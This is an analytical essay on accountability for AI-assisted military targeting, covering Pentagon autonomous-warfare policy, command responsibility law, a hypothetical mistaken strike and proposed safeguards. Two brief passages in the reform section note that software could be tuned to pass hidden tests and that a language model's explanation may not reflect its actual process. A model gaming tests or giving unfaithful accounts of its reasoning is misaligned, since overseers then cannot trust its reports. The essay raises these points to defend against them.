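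Policy also depends on people to apply it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten answers can't represent more than 300 projects. Still, unmonitored systems would be a serious problem for rules like those Vestner proposes, because a commander can't correct a setting without knowing its effects.

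The Pentagon is building an organisation to buy and use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", and that the systems would be tested in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat gives more realistic results than any test range, but the faults a trial is meant to find may harm bystanders, so a system on trial needs tighter ROE than a proven one.

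Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability and 7 January as the deadline for proposing its first commander. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful. Without legislation, the secretary can still delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

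The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the contest over cost. It doesn't specify who will set or approve engagement criteria. A single command could do this well, because it would see how the same settings performed in several theatres and could warn everyone about a bad one. But it could also spread a bad setting to every theatre at once.

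### Britain, France and China

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI sets a different limit, rejecting weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, this allows automatic air defence on a warship and stricter control in a town. It also lets the government decide what is appropriate, usually out of public view.

France comes closest to regulating the settings. In 2021 its defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it described as able to change their own rules of operation without assessment by military command. It accepted partly autonomous weapons if a commander assigns their tasks, such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. The depot gun would be acceptable under this approach if the base commander wrote its order and the software couldn't widen it.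 Because the commander could still write a very bad order, the approach protects civilians less reliably than it protects the chain of command.

China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, run without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that. On a strict reading, the ban would not cover a weapon that chose human targets by itself throughout its task if it could be switched off.

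## Who answers for an unlawful strike that AI helped to produce?

Under the American targeting doctrine of April 2026, an officer answers for an action that AI started. That officer could be reprimanded, lose command or go to prison, which requires the most proof. Commanders who order a crime are directly responsible for it, as the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains, while command responsibility covers those who fail to act against their subordinates' crimes.

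### What a prosecutor has to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. Article 28 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), sets out two versions of command responsibility, one for military commanders and one for other superiors, such as defence ministers.

| Element | Military commander | Civilian superior |
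|---|---|---|
| Control | Had effective command or authority, and control, over the forces | Had effective authority and control over the subordinates, and the crimes concerned activities within that control |
| Crime | The forces committed a crime that the court can try | The subordinates committed such a crime |
| Link | The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly | The same |
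| Knowledge | Knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances | Knew of them, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them |
| Failure to act | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation | The same |

Military and civilian superiors are held to different standards of knowledge, which matters for AI-accelerated targeting because civilians often set the pace of a campaign. A general who never opens a report about crimes by his troops may be guilty because he should have known, whereas a minister is guilty only if he knew or chose to ignore clear information. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants allege that both are responsible as civilian superiors for attacks intentionally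 directed at civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) describes them as a chance for the court to examine war crimes involving AI, subject to many "ifs", including whether anyone enforces the warrants.

National courts can apply similar rules. When the ICC had 123 members, the Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 that had put all or many of the requirements for military commanders into their own law. At least 50 other states had some provision for punishing commanders.

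### Yamashita, Čelebići and Bemba

Command responsibility took its modern form after the Second World War, with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines. Prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops, including a massacre of more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas Province, but did not charge him with ordering any of them. An American military commission convicted him, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. The majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops, as the extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* show.

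Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in Yamashita's case, wrote that American forces had destroyed the general's communications and then charged him with "the crime of inefficiency" for losing control of his troops. Murphy's objection would be much weaker for a headquarters that orders more strikes than its own staff can check, because the enemy did not cause that loss of control.

In the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Zdravko Mucić argued that only a formally appointed commander could be liable. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) rejected this argument because he had run the camp in practice. It also upheld the acquittal of Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated forces in the area but did not control the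 camp. "Substantial influence" over the people who commit crimes is not enough for liability, according to the paragraph reproduced in the IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*. To meet the tribunal's knowledge requirement, it was enough that the superior had general information that would have put him on notice of possible crimes.

The ICC's best-known decision on the subject made convictions harder. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese militia whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges sentenced him to 18 years, but three of the five appeal judges acquitted him, as the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, and had been wrong to blame him just because others carried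 out his measures badly. The two dissenting judges replied that Bemba could not point to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority had set the bar "quite low" for what a commander must do.

A general who ordered an audit of his targeting software could cite Bemba if his staff did it badly. He would have more trouble arguing that distance limited his control. He might be 2,000 km from the strike, but the software, its records and the people who use it could all be in his own headquarters.

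### A machine commits no crime

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors liable for crimes that other people commit. The ICC can try only natural persons, and under Article 30 most of its crimes require intent and knowledge. Targeting software that marks the wrong house therefore commits no crime, so its error alone does not make a superior liable under Article 28.

The officer who trusted the software may not have committed a war crime either. If he honestly believed the house was a headquarters, he did not mean to attack civilians. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact that removes the required mental element, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

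If no subordinate committed a crime, the case against the superior also fails. The words "should have known" refer to a superior's ignorance of other people's crimes, so they do not make a careless mistake about a target a crime.

Much then depends on whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough to convict. Article 30 covers consequences that a person knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and ICC judges have read this as virtual certainty, which excludes recklessness. The Yugoslav tribunal took a broader view in the Galić case, holding that an attacker who recklessly hits civilians can be guilty of attacking them wilfully. The UN mission's finding that the United States was reckless at Minab could therefore support a conviction under the tribunal's approach but probably not under the ICC's.

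### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known account of the problem in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous weapon that learns from experience and makes choices its makers can't predict, and asked who would be responsible if it committed an atrocity. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, especially if they had warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or the commander, who doesn't control which target it chooses. He also thought punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't bear full responsibility for what they do. Since he believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

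Many lawyers reply that whoever orders the use of a weapon is directly responsible for it. A commander may not choose each target, but he decides whether to launch the weapon, where, and for how long. If he sends it into a crowded market knowing that it can't tell fighters from shoppers, he has attacked the shoppers himself. A prosecutor wouldn't need Article 28 to charge him, just as they wouldn't need it to charge a commander who mined the market.

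This reply is convincing when the commander knew of the danger, but less so when he had good reason to trust the weapon. If engineers tested it thoroughly and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame. That is terrible for the victims, but the law already accepts it for ordinary weapons, as when a bomb with a hidden fault falls on the wrong street.

Cases are harder when several people were each a little careless. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that errors by autonomous weapons will usually come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, and proposes treating accountability as a matter for the whole system that produced the error. This is difficult for criminal courts because they try one person at a time.

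### One strike and four people

Suppose targeting software flags a building in a besieged city as a rocket workshop because its furnaces show up on thermal images. The building is a pottery where displaced families are sheltering, and a bomb kills 14 of them. Four people contributed to the strike.

The operator accepted the flag after 30 seconds. Her instructors had told her the software was 95 per cent accurate, and her orders did not require her to look at any pictures.

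The approving commander, a colonel, had read a week earlier that three of the last 20 unchecked flags in the city had turned out to be on civilian buildings. He believed this one was a workshop and didn't ask for a recent photograph.

A deputy defence minister had ordered 300 strikes a day. He had read a memo warning that the staff could check only 100 of them, and that about 15 per cent of unchecked flags were wrong.

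The supplier's engineer knew from tests that the program sometimes mistook furnaces for rocket workshops. He told his manager but left the fault out of the manual, because he expected the next update to fix it.

The table gives the likely result for each of them if a court could convict on that mental state. Negligence here means failing to notice or deal with a risk that a competent person would have dealt with.

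| Person | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Doubtful, because she followed her training and orders |
| Colonel | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Deputy minister | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Engineer | Not guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably guilty |

If 200 strikes a day went ahead unchecked and 15 per cent were wrong, about 30 a day would hit the wrong building. The deputy minister could be practically certain that civilians would die by mistake every day, although any particular strike was more likely than not to be right. Under the intent standard, a prosecutor could argue that he knew these deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime is intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and that he had ordered attacks on rocket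 workshops and had never heard of the pottery. The defence would probably win at the ICC, though the point is unsettled.

The standard applied to the colonel also affects whether the deputy minister can be held responsible. If recklessness is enough to convict the colonel, he has committed a crime, and a court can ask whether the deputy minister consciously ignored clear signs of it. If conviction requires that the colonel knew he was attacking civilians, he has committed no crime for which anyone above him could bear command responsibility.

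If the colonel had seen children in a photograph of the yard and approved the strike anyway, believing that there were no rockets inside, he would be guilty under all three standards, and the software's mistake would hardly matter.

AI can also contribute to a strike without hiding what the commanders knew. In late 2023 the Israeli military used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. According to *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool's estimate may have been uncertain, but people decided that the expected deaths were acceptable, and a court could examine that decision as in any other proportionality case.

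### Could judges adapt the existing rules?

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt command responsibility by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate", though only people would be punished. Commanders would have to make sure engineers had tested the software, monitor its performance and stop it if it went wrong, much as they train and supervise soldiers. Programmers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders, because they influence which targets the software selects.

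This is a sensible description of a careful commander's duties, but it has serious problems as a basis for convictions at the ICC. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and forbids extending a definition by analogy, and calling software a subordinate is an analogy. Čelebići also requires that a superior be able to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, and a programmer may have great influence over an operator but usually can't stop or punish her.

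Their other proposal is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly relied on it as its accessories. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* explains that international criminal law covers people who facilitate or incite crimes as well as those who physically commit them. Scharf and Bazzy draw on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons and support for an attack on the village of Bogoro but did not carry out the killings himself.

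The comparison with Katanga fails because the attackers' purposes differed. Under Article 25, a person who contributes to a group's crime must either know that the group intends to commit it or aim to further the group's criminal purpose. The fighters at Bogoro meant to kill villagers, but nobody involved in the pottery strike meant to kill the families, and the software had no intentions for anyone to share. Scharf and Bazzy argue that consciously accepting a substantial risk should be enough, and cite scholarship that reads Article 30 as allowing this, but the ICC's judges have so far read the article more narrowly. Their theory would fit a headquarters that deliberately used software to attack civilians, but existing law would already cover the officers in that case and anyone who knowingly helped them.

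Evidence is also a problem, because prosecutors may be unable to reconstruct why a program flagged a building, especially if the program has since been updated. *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems or fail to prevent their use. Commanders would be liable unless they could show that they had taken due care, which would give them a strong reason to ask for error rates and keep a record of them.

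But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so member states would have to amend the treaty before the ICC could use Cho's presumption. They would probably also have to amend Article 30 to make recklessness sufficient. The presumption is more practical for career decisions, where nobody risks prison. A defence ministry could require a commander to show that he took due care before it promoted him or gave him another command.

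Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would go further. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake that builds on a doctrine of the Yugoslav tribunal, which made members of a criminal group liable for other members' foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy object that even this doctrine requires the crimes to be foreseeable. They add that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it, finding that it had not been part of customary law in 1975. They also expect that strict liability would need a new treaty and warn that reopening negotiations could lead states to weaken the Geneva Conventions.

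A simpler objection to strict criminal liability is that, in the pottery case, it could send the operator to prison although she did everything her training and orders required. Officers who feared the same punishment might refuse to use software even when it protected civilians better than the alternative. Strict liability makes more sense when the defendant is an institution and the penalty is money.

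### Can suppliers be liable?

The ICC can't prosecute a company, but it can try an executive or an engineer. To convict someone under Article 25 of aiding a crime by providing the means for it, a prosecutor must prove that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Companies usually sell software to make money, so this purpose would be very hard to prove. A prosecutor could instead try to show that an executive intentionally contributed to a group's crime, knowing that the group intended to commit it.

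*Of Code and Consequence* cites an old precedent for convicting suppliers, the Zyklon B case, in which a British military court tried members of the firm that supplied poison gas to Nazi concentration camps. In 1946 the court convicted the owner and his deputy, who knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people, and acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. The supplier's engineer in the pottery case is in a much better legal position than any of them because his customer had no criminal plan.

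The case against AI suppliers could become stronger as a war goes on. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) notes that many systems need constant monitoring and updates from suppliers during use, and that some armed forces depend on the supplier's expertise to understand what they have bought. A bomb manufacturer may never learn where its bombs fell, but a company that updates targeting software every week may learn that its customer is using it to attack civilians deliberately. Its executives would then have to decide whether to continue. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) discusses the potential liability of such providers under the Rome Statute.

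Civil claims also face obstacles. Families of passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. A US appeals court ruled against them in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. The engineer's employer would probably rely on the same rule, even though the engineer left a known fault out of the manual.

### War torts

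A state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A 1907 Hague convention, which the United States has joined, has a similar rule. The Rome Statute does not affect this responsibility.

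Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed building on it in 2016 with what she called "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong that requires compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using it should then be liable for the violation. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to all weapons, and to civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones.

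Victims would gain from a legal right to compensation, because the size of voluntary payments seems to have depended heavily on how much pressure their government could apply. In 1996 the United States settled with Iran over Flight 655, paying $300,000 for each wage-earning Iranian victim and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting liability. It also paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade, and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, families received about $6,000 for each death.

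War torts would also give a defence ministry a financial reason to check targets. At $150,000 a death, the pottery strike would cost $2.1 million. If all 30 wrong strikes a day killed as many people, the ministry would owe $63 million a day, and hiring analysts to check the other 200 flags would be cheap by comparison. But states would have to agree to pay, and those that bomb most often have the least reason to sign. A rich country might also accept the payments as a cost of war and change nothing. Even so, war torts would do more for the pottery's survivors than any of the criminal proposals, because they would not have to prove what one person was thinking.

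### Kunduz and Kabul

Before AI-assisted targeting, armed forces rarely punished mistaken strikes severely. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates led to an open field, so the crew chose a nearby building that seemed to match the description. The charity had given American forces the hospital's location, and they had put it on their no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without loading the list.

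The military's own investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then headed Central Command, said that people typically reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts.

On 29 August 2021, American officers watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver was an aid worker, and a drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to discipline nobody.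 Scharf and Bazzy attribute the mistake to overreliance on data, although it was people who identified the driver as a threat.

There is a reasonable case for leniency. The Kunduz crew believed it was protecting allied troops, and some of its equipment had failed. The officers in Kabul were working three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. People who fear prison may also hide mistakes that investigators need to understand, which is one reason aviation safety inquiries try to avoid blame. These arguments apply better to a crew or an analyst than to senior officers who had time to fix the procedures. They also don't explain why nobody was even reprimanded for the Kabul strike.

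### How much of the gap comes from AI?

If an analyst rather than software had misread the thermal images in the pottery case, the ICC would still acquit the colonel, because he would still have believed that he was attacking a workshop. Most of the gap in international criminal law therefore comes from its requirement of intent and knowledge, which is older than military AI.

National law can punish faults less serious than war crimes. American military law covers negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, which can rest on simple negligence. Prosecutors could have considered such charges over Kunduz without proving a war crime. No one faced a court martial, more because of the American armed forces' choices than because of a gap in the law.

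AI widens the existing gap in accountability for mistaken strikes. A commander can discipline a military analyst who misreads images. When software makes the same mistake, part of the fault lies with a company whose staff are mostly outside military discipline. The operator's mistake also looks more reasonable, because her superiors told her to trust the software. And since AI increases the number of targets, a gap that once left a few mistaken strikes unpunished each year could leave 30 unpunished each day.

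The ICC can't make up for states that don't prosecute their own forces. Its treaty had 125 parties in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rome Statute*, but the United States, Israel, Iran, Russia, China and India had not joined. The court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. It claims jurisdiction on this basis over Gaza, because Palestine is a member, and over Ukraine, which joined in 2025. The Minab strike was in Iran, so the court could take it up only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States can veto a referral.

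Membership doesn't guarantee a case either. Afghanistan was an ICC member at the time of both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes. In 2021 the court's prosecutor, citing limited resources, decided to focus on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan and give those by American forces lower priority.

A government that wanted more accountability could start by using its existing laws. If the four people in the pottery case were American, a military prosecutor could charge the colonel with dereliction of duty for ignoring the report on false flags. The deputy minister would be harder to prosecute, because he is a civilian outside military law and setting a number of strikes is not in itself a crime. He could lose his job, but only if his government or its legislature wanted him removed.

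## What would armed forces have to redesign?

The deputy minister in the pottery case ordered 300 strikes a day from a staff that could check 100. His government could remove him afterwards, but a rule inside the armed force might have stopped the other 200 from going ahead unchecked. Some reforms of this kind would slow a commander down during a war, and others would take almost no time.

### Fewer strikes or more reviewers

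The most direct reform is to limit strikes to the number that reviewers can handle:

strikes per day = reviewers on duty × hours each works ÷ hours per review

If 100 reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend two hours on each target, the force can strike at most 400 targets a day. At that rate, 85 reviewers on duty could have covered the American average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. Allowing for days off, the force would have needed about 120 reviewers.

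A cap would mainly slow strikes on targets found after the fighting starts, because reviewers can validate targets for the opening attack in advance. The same 100 reviewers could validate 2,000 targets in the five days before a war, then recheck all of them in a single shift at 15 minutes each. Once the fighting starts, if software proposes 600 targets a day and reviewers can handle 400, the queue grows by 200 a day and the commander has to decide which targets wait.

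The cap needs an exemption for urgent threats, such as a launcher about to fire, and commanders will be tempted to call too many targets urgent. They could also raise the cap by cutting each review to two minutes. Someone outside the command would have to set the minimum review time and count the exemptions.

The evidence for a cap is indirect. Accounts from Gaza describe checks that shrank when superiors wanted more targets, but they can't show how many mistakes a cap would have prevented. War on the Rocks argues instead for using AI to speed up oversight, which it expects to require more trust in the technology than governments are now comfortable with. The two ideas are compatible. If a new tool halves the time a proper review takes, the cap doubles, provided tests show that reviewers using the tool still catch the same mistakes.

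### Target records that expire

Nobody had corrected the Minab school's record for almost seven years. An expiry date would have made the record unusable until someone looked at the site again. Each record would show when it was last checked against new evidence, and after a set period the targeting software would block it from strike lists. A bridge might need a check once a year, a building near homes once a month, and a house linked to one person a check on the day of the attack.

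Checking a bank of 20,000 fixed sites twice a year, at 15 minutes a check, takes 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts. Nearly all of this work happens before a war, so it causes little delay during one. Minab is good evidence that the problem exists. But an expiry date can't guarantee a careful check, because an analyst facing 500 expired entries on the eve of a war might renew them all without looking at an image. The system should therefore require a recent image and the name of the person who examined it.

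Linking databases would address the problem with the analyst's 2019 note, which never reached the main target database. If someone recorded a doubt about an entry in one system, every other system would suspend that entry until the doubt was resolved. But intelligence agencies keep some systems separate for security, and linking them would give a spy or hacker more to steal. The link could carry only a warning that the entry is disputed, without revealing the source of the doubt.

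### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Targeting software usually searches for evidence that something is a target, but it can also search for evidence that it isn't, such as a playground, a clinic's listing or a newer photograph that contradicts the file. The functions Palantir added to Maven after Minab recheck the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying factors and inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. War on the Rocks proposes a broader version, a "live red team" (a red team is a group whose job is to argue against the plan) that would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria.

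Running the check takes little time, but people have to read the alerts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. A check that catches 15 of them and also flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound targets produces 64 alerts, which take 32 hours to read at half an hour each. If it flags 30 per cent of the sound targets, it produces 309 alerts, and tired staff will probably start dismissing them.

The only public evidence that Maven's new check works is a claim by one anonymous person. A commander who doesn't know how many mistakes the check misses can't treat a target with no alert as cleared, as staff at Central Command reportedly did before Minab.

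Officials may also use such tools to justify cutting staff. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut people who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection". That could be true of old satellite pictures, which software can compare far faster than people can, but it is harder to believe of a command where only one person remains to act on the alerts.

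### The American civilian harm programme

The people the Pentagon cut belonged to its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, the most ambitious recent attempt to make protecting civilians part of an armed force's routine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the programme in January 2022. The plan that followed in August had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025.

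Staff in the Pentagon's civilian protection program worked on individual targets. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) explains that they watched who went in and out of a building, estimated how many civilians were nearby and asked whether a smaller bomb would do. Some acted as red teams and argued against proposed strikes.

According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, a steering committee of senior officials ran the programme. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence taught courses, did research and provided expertise to the regional commands, which also hired their own specialists. The Defense Intelligence Agency became responsible for analysing the civilian surroundings of military operations. The Army reopened a school for red teams and was building a database in which every command would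 record civilian harm in the same format.

The programme had problems before it was cut. Fourteen parts of the department told the inspector general that they struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee didn't name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, and some of its entries were as vague as "combatant commands". None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline.

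In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders to choose between cutting the civilian-protection programme's staff by 65 per cent, keeping a small office in Washington and ending the programme. Nine chose the first option, the mildest, and two asked to keep everything, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command wanted to keep its team and said it needed at least nine people. Defense One puts that team at 16 people, while other reports put it at ten. Across the department, the programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

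Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for the database and the red team instructors, and staff had left or moved to other jobs. One command official told the inspector general that they didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

Most of the programme, including the posts at regional commands and the reviews of targets, rested on policy and could fade without a signed order. Congress had required two parts by law, a policy on civilian casualties and a centre of excellence. The centre survived, though The New Republic, citing The Intercept, reports that its staff fell from 40 to nine. The under secretary for policy argued that the Pentagon was obeying the law because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed because the law also lists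 the work the centre must do. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll blamed some of the disruption on restructuring, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

A law that requires an office to exist protects civilians much less than one that also sets its staffing and its role in approving strikes. Under a stricter rule, the force couldn't approve a planned strike near homes, schools or clinics until a civilian harm officer had signed the file. A senior commander could overrule the officer, but only in writing. If 100 of 1,000 planned targets needed this review and each took an hour, 13 people could finish in one eight-hour shift, so Central Command's 16 would have been enough. For urgent strikes, an officer on the watch floor might have a minute or two, which is enough time to warn about a known shelter but not to study the surrounding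 street.

It is hard to measure how many lives the programme saved. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said its policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm of the past year, but many of them had worked on the programme or supported it. An American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes. The cuts to the programme were under way by then, but the United States was also bombing more, so it is unclear how many of those deaths the missing staff would have prevented.

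In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size. Fadel and Bowman reported that Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August.

### Logs and named owners

After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. War on the Rocks warns that software which reaches a target "by a route no one can follow" would prevent an armed force from learning in this way. A useful log would record the software version, the data it used, the age of each picture, every dismissed alert, who opened which file and for how long, and who approved the strike. Investigators with such a log could establish in minutes whether anyone had opened a recent picture of the Minab school.

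Logging takes almost no time during an operation because the software does it. Assaad and Dorsey want designers to build auditability in from the start, which is easier than adding it later. The force also has to keep old versions of the software, or investigators can't rerun the case. A log can show that an officer had a photograph open for 40 seconds, but not that the officer looked at it properly. A language model's written explanation is even weaker evidence, because it may not match the process that produced the answer. The force should send copies of the logs to an office outside the command, since the people under investigation might otherwise control the record.

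Every threshold and setting, such as Lavender's minimum score, should also have a named officer responsible for it. That officer would have to sign each change, state the expected error rate and set a date for the permission to expire. The rules of engagement could set the rank required. Signing takes minutes, and the officer can delegate small changes within fixed limits.

The civilian harm programme shows what can happen when no one clearly owns a task, and the problem extends beyond it. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a 2025 hearing on military AI that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence has appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose work appears in its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

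The Pentagon can assign responsibility quickly when it wants to remove a delay. A recent memorandum on counter-drone weapons requires every approval barrier to have an owner, a timeline and a way to appeal, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Anyone who refuses a request must give written reasons. The Pentagon could just as easily require written reasons from anyone who lowers a threshold.

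### Tests after each update, and people to run them

Assaad and Dorsey want testing and legal review to continue throughout a system's life, including after updates. A force could keep several thousand past cases whose answers it has confirmed and run every new version on them. It would deploy an update only if the error rate had not risen for any important group, such as schools or people wrongly linked to a phone. It would have to hide some cases from the supplier, whose engineers could otherwise tune the software to pass.

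These tests need not slow targeting, because the old version can keep running while engineers test the new one. If the old version has a dangerous fault that needs an urgent fix, however, it may be safer to switch the function off. The counter-drone memorandum allows services to skip a repeat safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This is sensible for cosmetic changes, such as repainting a gun, but a new model inside targeting software should count as a material change until a test shows otherwise.

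The Pentagon has fewer independent testers than it used to. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office later grew back to 45 posts, but the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report a case of this happening.

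The GAO's October 2026 survey covered ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials from six projects said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ. Officials also reported gaps in monitoring. Most projects had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

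In April, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI strategy, and most posts in its Responsible AI Division were empty, Military Times reported. A working council meant to share solutions didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter, although the department's 2022 strategy required one. Officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems while the council wasn't meeting that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon accepted the Government Accountability Office's recommendations to write the charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

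### A sampling audit

An armed force can measure how often its whole process approves wrong targets by rechecking a random sample of those approved. Suppose auditors draw 300, investigate each from the beginning and find no mistakes. If one approved target in 100 were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and it would be lower at any higher error rate. The auditors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent.

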